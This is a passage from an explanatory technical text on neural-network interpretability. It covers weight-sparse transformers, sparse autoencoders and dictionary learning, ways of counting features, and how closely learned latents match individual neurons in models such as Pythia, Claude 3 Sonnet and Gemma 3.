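The result depends on the loss function. If the model minimises the squared error between its prediction and the correct answer, spreading a prediction evenly over k tokens gives a loss of 1 − 1/k. The neuron for A alone gives a loss of (3/4)(2/3) = 0.5, and so does the neuron for A or B. Bricken and colleagues point out that squared error can even favour the monosemantic neuron if some features matter more than others. But because language models are trained with cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

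I would put this conclusion more narrowly.

The model in the example has one neuron for four features. With four neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. The example therefore shows that sparse activations don't help when neurons are scarce, but it doesn't show what happens in a much wider network.

### Setting most weights to zero

A wider network normally requires more computation. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that models are limited by computation, not by the number of neurons. If extra neurons added almost no computation, a network could split each polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones.

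In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made networks wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. They trained transformers on Python code. Most had 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at the start and gradually lowered the fraction over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations to about 1 in 4.

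Spreading a feature out uses more of the model's few nonzero weights. A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read a feature from 100 residual coordinates, but only one to read it from a single coordinate. Limiting the number of nonzero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, since rotating a matrix of mostly zeros would fill it with nonzero numbers.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and individual reads from and writes to the residual stream. The connections between nodes are nonzero weights.

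Their pruning method gives every node a switch and uses gradient descent to find which nodes can be off, minimising a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Each switch is a step function, which has no useful gradient, so they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve. A node that is off is held at its average value over the training data instead of being set to zero, which is called mean ablation. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

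Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in the first MLP layer detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

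The researchers used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict errors in the unpruned model. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If that's right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit the second closing bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it add one too many. Both errors occurred. Long lists also caused the first error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they measure nesting depth in a similar way.

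Greater sparsity made the circuits smaller but the models worse at predicting text. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Much of this difference arises because graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers very quickly, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The researchers don't expect this method ever to produce a frontier model.

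Even these models aren't fully monosemantic, since concepts in the more complex tasks were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any network, or that their models are still too narrow. Their models have thousands of dimensions, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents. If width is the problem, training for monosemantic neurons would mean making the model itself about as wide as an overcomplete dictionary.

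For models that already exist, researchers tried training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with small translation layers between them. They could then change one meaningful unit in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. Changing a unit that tracks quote type sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a string with a single quote. Changing a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

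### Do the circuits match the model?

A small circuit that does the task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance, so the nodes do matter. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. First, setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes in normal text must not affect the task. Second, swapping two values of a node that are claimed to mean the same thing must not affect it either. The circuits met the second requirement only for some tasks, and in early experiments the first was much harder to meet than mean ablation, which only sets irrelevant nodes to their average.

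In 2026 a researcher replicated the work with small models trained on simple stories and found more serious problems. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable, but the pruning method could also find circuits for tasks the model doesn't do. Choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a normal task, took around 10 nodes. When the researcher changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy.

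Circuits for sensible tasks could also work differently from the full model. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all words, although it focuses on the name in the full model. Some nodes responded to different things before and after pruning. Another task used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matched the first name. The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Many circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have been using the same shortcut.

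This replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero instead of their mean, because that gave smaller circuits. The researcher acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, so the results may overstate the problem with the original circuits. One commenter suggested removing random or deliberately chosen sets of nodes, which would make it harder for pruning to find nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to weight-sparse training. The successful predictions about nested lists are better evidence than circuit size, because they concern the behaviour of the full model.

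Some further evidence doesn't depend on small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted, far more than in dense models.

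## Why an overcomplete dictionary, and how is one found?

Weight-sparse training produces a new model. To interpret an existing model, researchers have to find the feature directions in its activations. If there are no more feature directions than neurons, the features may just be rotated relative to the neurons, and a better set of axes would make them all readable. New axes are much easier to find than an overcomplete dictionary, so it makes sense to consider them first.

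### Could better axes be enough?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions such that the vectors' projections onto them are as statistically independent as possible. In its usual form, each method returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions.

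In the rotated example, French had the direction (0.71, 0.71) and code had (−0.71, 0.71). If the two features are independent and vary equally, the activation vectors have the same variance in every direction, so PCA can't identify the right axes. ICA can, because sparse features have very non-Gaussian values and mixtures of them look more Gaussian. ICA is therefore the stronger alternative to a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compares its dictionaries with PCA, ICA, the model's own axes and random directions.

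If a layer has three independent features in two dimensions, neither PCA nor ICA can give each feature its own direction. Shi and colleagues measure whether a decoder can recover more features than dimensions using a ratio called the packing degree. This is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to within a chosen error, divided by the number of dimensions. Perpendicular directions cannot give a value above 1. When two rare features share one dimension as [1, −1], the packing degree is 2 for a decoder with a ReLU. For a linear decoder it is 0 at any reasonable tolerance, because linear readouts explain only half of each feature's variance.

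For a language model, the test might be to recover 1,000 properties of the text from 512 neurons. The properties couldn't just be combinations of one another, since anyone can compute 1,000 different weighted sums of 512 numbers. Linear probes couldn't pass the test, because if the properties are uncorrelated, the probes explain at most 512/1,000 of their variance on average, or about 51%. The decoder therefore has to be nonlinear and use sparsity.

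Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have mostly assumed that a sparse overcomplete dictionary exists, searched for one, and then checked how good it is.

### Recovering a long list from a short one

In the two-neuron layer, with French at (1, 0), code at (0, 1) and DNA at (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (0.6, 0.8) has more than one explanation. The feature values only have to satisfy two equations:

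French + 0.6 × DNA = 0.6

code + 0.8 × DNA = 0.8

With three unknowns and two equations, there are infinitely many solutions. Three of them are:

| French | code | DNA | Active features | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |

The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute feature values. If DNA has the value t, the penalty is 1.4 − 0.4t, so it is lowest when DNA accounts for the whole vector. All the feature directions have length one, so the L1 penalty is the length of a path from the origin to the activation vector along those directions, and no path is shorter than the straight line. Therefore, when a single feature accounts for the vector exactly, no other combination of features has a lower L1 penalty.

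With two active features there is no such guarantee. A program with French comments might have the activation vector (1, 1), from the French and code features at strength 1 each, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. DNA at 1.25 with French at 0.25 gives the same vector and a penalty of only 1.5. Both explanations use two features, but the wrong one has the lower L1 penalty.

Minimising the number of active features instead would be much harder. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 20 active features out of 4,096, and no known efficient method always finds the best choice. Minimising the L1 cost is a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve. Shi and colleagues report that this minimisation recovers every sufficiently sparse list exactly if the directions meet a condition called restricted isometry, which roughly means that the directions in any small group are nearly perpendicular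 to each other. Random directions usually meet this condition, but we would have to check it for a trained network before applying the guarantee. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) think that feature directions in large language models probably overlap too much for the classical guarantees.

Dictionary learning must also find the directions, which is harder and requires many activation vectors. If most tokens in the two-neuron layer had only one active feature, a plot of their activation vectors would show three rays from the origin, one for each feature. When several features are active at once, the rays are no longer visible, but the true directions may still be the ones that allow the sparsest description of the data. Neuroscientists used this idea in the 1990s to decompose natural images, and found components that resembled the responses of cells in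 the primary visual cortex.

### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a single hidden layer and learns the directions and the feature values together. Bricken and colleagues used this form:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a list f with one number for each latent (learned unit). The second line is the decoder, which turns f into x̂, a reconstruction of x. The columns of W_d are the dictionary. For 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, each of the two weight matrices has about 2.1 million entries.

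Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The values fᵢ are never negative, so their sum is the L1 penalty. λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count doesn't change when an active latent becomes slightly weaker, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't reduce it.

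Training usually keeps each column of W_d at length one. Otherwise the network could halve every fᵢ and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

The first evidence that such a simple network can find the right directions came from artificial data, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated vectors from random feature directions, using twice as many directions as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers trained autoencoders on these vectors, matched each true direction to the most similar learned one, and averaged the cosine similarities. The autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely, even with dictionaries up to eight times too large.

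The sparsity penalty had to fall within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. When it was too low, the autoencoder could rebuild the data accurately with the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary is correct.

### Dead latents and shrinkage

Some latents die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. A ReLU that always outputs zero passes back no gradient, so a dead latent cannot recover. According to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of the dictionary can be dead in a badly tuned autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of latents that had been inactive for many steps, matching them to activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This gave them more useful latents from a dictionary of the same size.

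The L1 penalty also makes active latents too weak. In a simple example from a comment on Conjecture's report, a single latent has to reconstruct the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the latent's value. If the latent outputs v, the loss is (2 − v)² + v, which is lowest at v = 1.5. With a penalty coefficient of λ, the best output is λ/2 below the target, or zero if the target is less than λ/2.

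Later variants avoid this shrinkage by separating whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. Gated autoencoders compute the two separately. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent, leave values above it unchanged, and set all others to zero.

Suppose the encoder computes 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for four latents. TopK with k = 2 keeps 3 and 1.2, and so does JumpReLU with thresholds of 1. If the values for another token are 3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, JumpReLU keeps only the 3, but TopK also keeps the 0.4 because it always keeps two values. Batch TopK fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones.

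TopK needs less tuning because k sets the sparsity directly. Researchers commonly set k between 32 and 150. JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstructions at equal sparsity. However, its thresholds are step functions, so training needs a substitute gradient, as it did for the pruning switches in weight-sparse circuits. Barez and colleagues warn that a dictionary with better scores for accuracy and sparsity isn't reliably more useful.

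Transcoders, a related method, predict an MLP block's output from its input through a layer of sparse latents. They approximate the block's computation, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one place.

### Why not search for the best code?

An SAE's encoder is a crude way to solve the recovery problem. It multiplies each activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, while the classical methods run a separate search for each one. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the autoencoder because it was practical for billions of vectors and because they worried that a stronger method would recover features the model itself couldn't access.

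In the two-neuron layer, an encoder can detect French with ReLU(x₁ − 0.75x₂), which equals the strength of French when only French is active and zero when only code or only DNA is active. A similar formula works for code, but none works for DNA. DNA's direction lies between the other two, so any weighted sum that is zero or negative for both French and code is also zero or negative for DNA.

A bias solves only part of the problem. ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4) gives 1 for DNA at full strength and 0 for French or code up to strength 1, but it also gives 0 for DNA at strength 0.8 or below. A search for the sparsest explanation would find DNA at any strength. A neuron in the next layer has the same limitation as the encoder, so it couldn't detect the weak DNA that such a search would find.

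The example also shows why the encoder and the decoder may need different weights. The direction of French is (1, 0), but the weights that detect it without interference from DNA are (1, −0.75). Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both, partly because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be similar. This did no harm on the residual stream, but they saw somewhat worse performance on MLP activations.

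The argument that an autoencoder is about as powerful as the model is only approximate. A model with many layers can combine several neurons to detect a feature that a one-step encoder misses. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, no later neurons take the activations as input. For 8 billion vectors, the stronger reason to use an autoencoder is probably that its encoder takes little compute.

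### How much of the layer does a dictionary capture?

Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model on 100 billion tokens. They chose a single layer because a small model probably has fewer features, because they could train it for a very long time at low cost, and because each latent then has an almost linear effect on the output.

"Towards Monosemanticity" sets three conditions for a dictionary. People should be able to say when each latent is active, its effects on the model's output should fit that description, and the latents together should account for much of what the MLP block does. The paper tests the third condition by replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. On its scale, the intact model scores 100%, and a model with all neurons set to zero scores 0%.

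A dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP block provides. One with 131,072 latents, 32 times as many, recovered 94.5%, cutting the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%.

Bricken and colleagues were cautious about judging a dictionary by any single number, having looked for one to guide their work and found none that satisfied them. One candidate was the total information needed to describe the latents and the remaining error. Dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token sometimes scored better on this measure because they had low errors, and the scores generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed. Loss recovered has a similar weakness, since a weaker sparsity penalty makes accurate reconstruction easier.

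They also pointed out that an autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its latents could in theory describe patterns in the training text that the model doesn't use. They checked selected latents for this by removing each one and measuring how the model's predictions changed. They added that their results might be less likely to carry over to deeper models because effects in a one-layer model are almost linear.

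A more basic problem with using loss recovered to choose between neurons and dictionaries is that the 512 neurons themselves score 100%, as does any rotation of them, because neither changes the activation vector. The figures of 79% and 94.5% measure how much accuracy remains after switching to a sparser description. The case for switching has to rest on other evidence, such as whether the latents are easier to understand.

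### Does the number of latents count the features?

An autoencoder with 131,072 latents returns 131,072 directions whether or not the model has that many features. Some latents may be dead, but even finding many active, interpretable ones doesn't show that the model uses superposition.

For example, take the layer in which French and code are the only features and each has its own neuron, so there is no superposition. Suppose that programs with French comments are common and have the activation vector (1, 1). With two latents, the L1 penalty for this vector is 2. A third latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the vector alone, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favors learning three latents, for French, code and French-commented code. All three are easy to interpret, but the layer still has only two features.

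Conjecture's experiments on artificial data suggested that dead latents might indicate the right dictionary size. Dead latents were very rare when the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features, and they appeared when it was too large or the penalty was too strong. But when the researchers trained autoencoders on a small six-layer language model, they found no dead latents even in their largest dictionaries. Dictionaries of different sizes also matched each other much less closely than they had on the artificial data.

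The report mentioned very weak evidence that a 256-dimensional space might hold more than 100,000 features. Its author later regretted giving a number because many people had read too much into it, and he strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained.

Bereska and colleagues tried to measure the number of features in a way that depends less on the size of the dictionary. They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

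F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.18, so rare and weak latents add little to F. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that features share neurons because there are too few for each feature to have its own.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The values from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' weights. They also tested it on models that reverse or sort sequences, two tasks in which features are active too often to share neurons well. When they reduced the number of dimensions in these models, F stayed at or below that number and the models eventually failed. This control shows that the method doesn't find superposition everywhere.

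The sparsity penalty determined whether F depended on the size of the dictionary. In a network with 64 neurons, the researchers tried dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. With a penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing, which they attribute to feature splitting, where several latents divide one feature between them. With a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features altogether. Researchers therefore need to know the right penalty to get the right count.

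In one MLP block of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, but a figure caption gives 10,000 and describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio implies about 500 neurons, which is close to the 512 dimensions of the model's residual stream. The comparison therefore seems to be with the size of the MLP output, and the block itself probably has more neurons.

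The measure can also be too high or too low. In the layer with French and code at right angles, if the latents for French, code and French-commented code have equal shares, F is 3 for two neurons, falsely indicating superposition. If three features do share two neurons, but one accounts for 90% of the activation and the others for 5% each, F is about 1.5, which fails to indicate the superposition.

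Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder and assumes that features are linear and contribute independently. They recommend using it to compare networks under identical settings and advise against reading it as a literal count of features.

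## How many neurons does one feature use in a language model?

We can count the neurons that one dictionary direction involves, even if nobody can say how many features the layer has. The count depends a lot on how we measure involvement.

### Measures of spread

A latent's direction has one entry for each neuron, called its weight on that neuron. Counting the nonzero weights is little use, because in a trained dictionary nearly all of them differ at least slightly from zero. We can instead count the weights above a threshold such as 0.1, or use the participation ratio, which needs no threshold:

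PR = (Σ dⱼ²)² / Σ dⱼ⁴

Here dⱼ is the weight on neuron j. If a direction has equal weights on n neurons and zero elsewhere, its PR is n. In the two-neuron layer, French at (1, 0) has a PR of 1, and DNA at (0.6, 0.8) has a PR of about 1.85. The direction with 0.99 on one neuron and 0.14 on another has a PR of 1.04. A random direction over 512 neurons has a PR of about 170 rather than 512 because its weights are unequal.

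Another measure compares activations instead of weights. Researchers record the activations of a latent and all the neurons over many tokens, compute the Pearson correlation between the latent and each neuron, and report the highest. A value of 1 means some neuron rises and falls in exact proportion to the latent. The measure shows whether one neuron could replace the latent, but if none can, it doesn't show how many neurons would be needed.

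Probes let researchers estimate how many neurons a feature needs without a dictionary. They pick a property, such as "this text is in French", and train a classifier that can use only k neurons. The smallest k that gives good accuracy is the estimate.

### Why weights and correlations disagree

Suppose that in the two-neuron layer, code is active on 5% of tokens, French on 0.2% and DNA on 0.1%, independently and always at strength 1. DNA has a weight of 0.8 on neuron 2 and 0.6 on neuron 1. But neuron 2's correlation with DNA is only about 0.12, because when it is active, the cause is nearly always code. Neuron 1's correlation with DNA is higher, about 0.39, because French, which also activates it, is rarer than code. DNA's weight on a neuron is how much the neuron's activation changes when DNA is present, while the correlation also depends on what else activates the neuron.

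Neurons can also differ in scale. If a neuron's activations are usually large, a latent can have a large weight on it but change it by only a small proportion. Bricken and colleagues suspected this after a few early experiments in which they could find a neuron resembling a latent by using correlations but not by looking at the largest weights. They considered correlation the more reliable way to find a matching neuron.

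But correlation can also be low when a latent does match a neuron. Suppose a neuron is active for a rare property, and a dictionary divides that property equally among n latents that are never active together. If the neuron and the latents are each either on or off, each latent's correlation with the neuron is about 1/√n, even if the latent has most of its weight on that neuron. This is 0.58 for three latents and 0.29 for twelve. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a latent uses many neurons, especially in a very large dictionary.

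### Four latents in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues examined a few latents of their 512-neuron model in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. It isn't the only latent for Arabic. For example, another is sometimes active on the prefix "al-" when this one is not.

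To check that the dictionary hadn't just returned a neuron, "Towards Monosemanticity" looked for Arabic script among the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic, in a single text. Of its other 19 texts, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

The Arabic latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. A random unit vector in 512 dimensions would have about 12 weights that large, because its weights have a standard deviation of about 0.044. If the direction were spread evenly, every weight would have a magnitude of about 0.044 and none would reach 0.1. The Arabic direction is therefore more concentrated than a random one, but it isn't the axis of a single neuron.

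The count of 27 barely constrains the largest weights, since it is compatible with a participation ratio anywhere from about 2 to about 260. However, the three largest weights are all negative, so the latent lowers those neurons' values in the reconstruction when it is active. Even if one of these neurons dominated the direction, it would become less active on Arabic text, so it couldn't serve as an Arabic detector.

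The 27 neurons might still partly cancel one another, leaving a sharper version of a single neuron's response. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by finding the neuron that correlates best with the latent over about 40 million tokens. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of what activates it. Its effect on the output is also mixed, and many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean.

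They did the same for latents that respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. For each property, they wrote a simple statistical test based on the characters in the text and measured how strongly the latent's activation correlated with the test's result.

| Latent | Correlation with the test | Best-correlated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Responds to a mixture of non-English languages |
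| DNA | 0.80 | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it |
| base64 | 0.38 | Correlation 0.18; also responds to code, HTML and parts of URLs |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Correlation 0.1; the same neuron as for Arabic |

The low figure for base64 is probably mostly due to the test being too broad. It also detects hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate latent. The DNA test was too narrow and missed sequences with spaces or punctuation, which the latent correctly responded to.

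The DNA feature is also a real example where weights and correlations identify different neurons. The neuron with the highest weight in the DNA direction isn't the one that correlates best with the latent, and none of that highest-weight neuron's strongest examples contain DNA.

The dictionary divides base64 among three latents: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. This split alone is unlikely to explain the low correlation of 0.18. If a dedicated base64 neuron were split equally among three latents, the correlation would still be 0.58 by the 1/√n rule. A correlation of 0.18 would require a split into about 30 equal parts.

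Bricken and colleagues call these latents "cherry-picked" because they chose properties that a simple test can detect from the characters. They wanted to show that at least some latents aren't copies of neurons, and accepted that others might be. The four properties are rare and seldom occur together, so by the theory of superposition they should be among the most likely to share neurons. The same research group had earlier found a base64 neuron in a model with the SoLU activation function, so base64 isn't spread across many neurons in every model.

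### The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

A random sample of latents gives a better idea of what is typical. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. A latent there could still just be tracking one neuron from an earlier layer.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* correlated a random subset of latents from a dictionary of about one million with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the highest correlation with any neuron was 0.3 or lower. That is low, since taking the maximum over so many neurons tends to raise the figure. A manual comparison of a random set of latents with their best-matching neurons found almost no resemblance in meaning. The latents also didn't correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream.

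This is fairly strong evidence that most of these latents don't simply duplicate individual neurons from earlier layers, but it doesn't show how many neurons each latent uses. A residual-stream latent can combine contributions from neurons in many layers with information moved by attention. Correlations can also be low because several latents split a property that one neuron represents. If a dictionary of a million latents divided one neuron's property into twelve equal parts, all twelve latents would be among the 82%.

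### Probes with few neurons

If we start from a property instead of a latent, how the dictionary divides up features no longer matters. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. The properties included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation.

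Trying every set of k neurons is impractical, so for most values of k they used adaptive thresholding. This method starts with the neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property. It trains a probe on them, keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients, and repeats with the smaller set, reducing k from 256 to 1. For small k they could also use an optimisation method that provably finds the best set. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe detects.

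On average, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy fell as models grew, but the trend varied with the kind of property. It was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, while parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number in every model. For some of the simplest properties, such as capitalisation or whitespace, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough neurons to use separate ones for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, so it has less need for one neuron that covers all text in capitals.

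The compound word "social security" is two tokens, and it means something different from either word alone. For each of 21 such compounds, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to its words in other combinations. They found many single neurons that separated the two kinds of example almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The single-neuron probe (k = 1) had succeeded only because its test data didn't contain those phrases.

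Three neurons in one early layer of a language model all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. In a simplified example where each neuron's activation is either 0 or 1 and no other phrase activates more than one of the three, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase.

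A layer could detect far more phrases than it has neurons by using a different set of three neurons for each phrase. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, one can choose nearly 700,000 sets of three such that no two sets share more than one neuron. Each neuron would then help detect about 1,000 phrases. This works because only one phrase can end at a given token, so the signals of different phrases never add up. Real neurons are noisier than this example assumes.

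Gurnee and colleagues also found that the best individual neurons predicted the compound words better than the best random combinations of neurons. Usually one to five neurons stood out from the rest. As they let the probe use more neurons, its error fell steadily and then abruptly stopped falling. They think it plausible that the number of neurons at that point is the number the model uses for the feature.

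**Context neurons.** For properties of a whole passage, however, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that seem to be active almost only in French text, in code written in the programming language Go, or in US patent documents. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use it. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers.

A model can use many neurons for French even if one of them detects French almost perfectly. Setting the French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, setting one such neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%, presumably because other neurons have much the same function. A probe is meant to find the smallest set of neurons that is enough to detect a property, so it can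 leave out any number of others that carry the same information.

A probe can also make a feature look spread across several neurons when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a probe for living female footballers might need three neurons, each with a single clear meaning. Olah calls this composition. For such reasons, Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. A claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

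### Newer and larger models

The Pythia models are small by current standards. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how closely latents match neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It used 13 public transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP block's output from its input.

A neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which first goes through an activation function. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a high cosine similarity with those of the same neuron, usually with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. At 0.6, only 36% of the direction's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, so a neuron feature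 can differ substantially from the neuron it matches.

Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, the shares were as follows, using the 0.6 threshold and the sparser of the available transcoders:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of latents | Their share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
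| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

In the other models, neuron features accounted for 38% to 65% of activations at the same relative depth. Among the Gemma models, this share rises with size partly because larger models have more neurons for the latents to match. The number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 to 21,504, while all four dictionaries have about 262,000 latents.

This finding is mostly compatible with the Claude 3 Sonnet result, though the two appear to conflict. Templeton and colleagues counted latents, and in most of these transcoders the large majority of latents match no neuron either. Neuron features make up most of the activations because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. The methods also differ, since a transcoder describes one MLP block, while the Sonnet dictionary describes a residual stream fed by many blocks. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B,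 a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, which would lower the correlation between them even where the weights match well.

The share of activations that come from neuron features also depends on depth. In Gemma 3 4B, it was almost zero in the early layers and passed 50% around the middle of the model. This fits the Pythia results, where the first quarter of the layers showed the strongest signs of superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that the early-layer figures vary with how the transcoder was trained.

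They also repeated the probing experiments, using 113 classification tasks. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages for probes on neurons were:

| Model | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 |
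| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the first neuron. The scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layer that did best on the test data for each task. Another table in the paper gives 0.856 instead of 0.883 for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, so small differences between models may not mean much.

Two-word phrases were again the exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Depending on the layer, the average AUC was 0.85 to 0.89 with one neuron and 0.98 to 0.99 with eight. The text that most strongly activated the best neuron for a phrase never contained that phrase, whereas the top text for the best transcoder latent contained it in 75.6% of cases. So these neurons help detect phrases but aren't dedicated to them.

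The result was less extreme in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks but uses only a few of them for each token, which allows it to have about 92,000 neurons. For 20.1% of the phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best neuron in these blocks contained the phrase. This preliminary result is what one would expect if a shortage of neurons causes features to share them.

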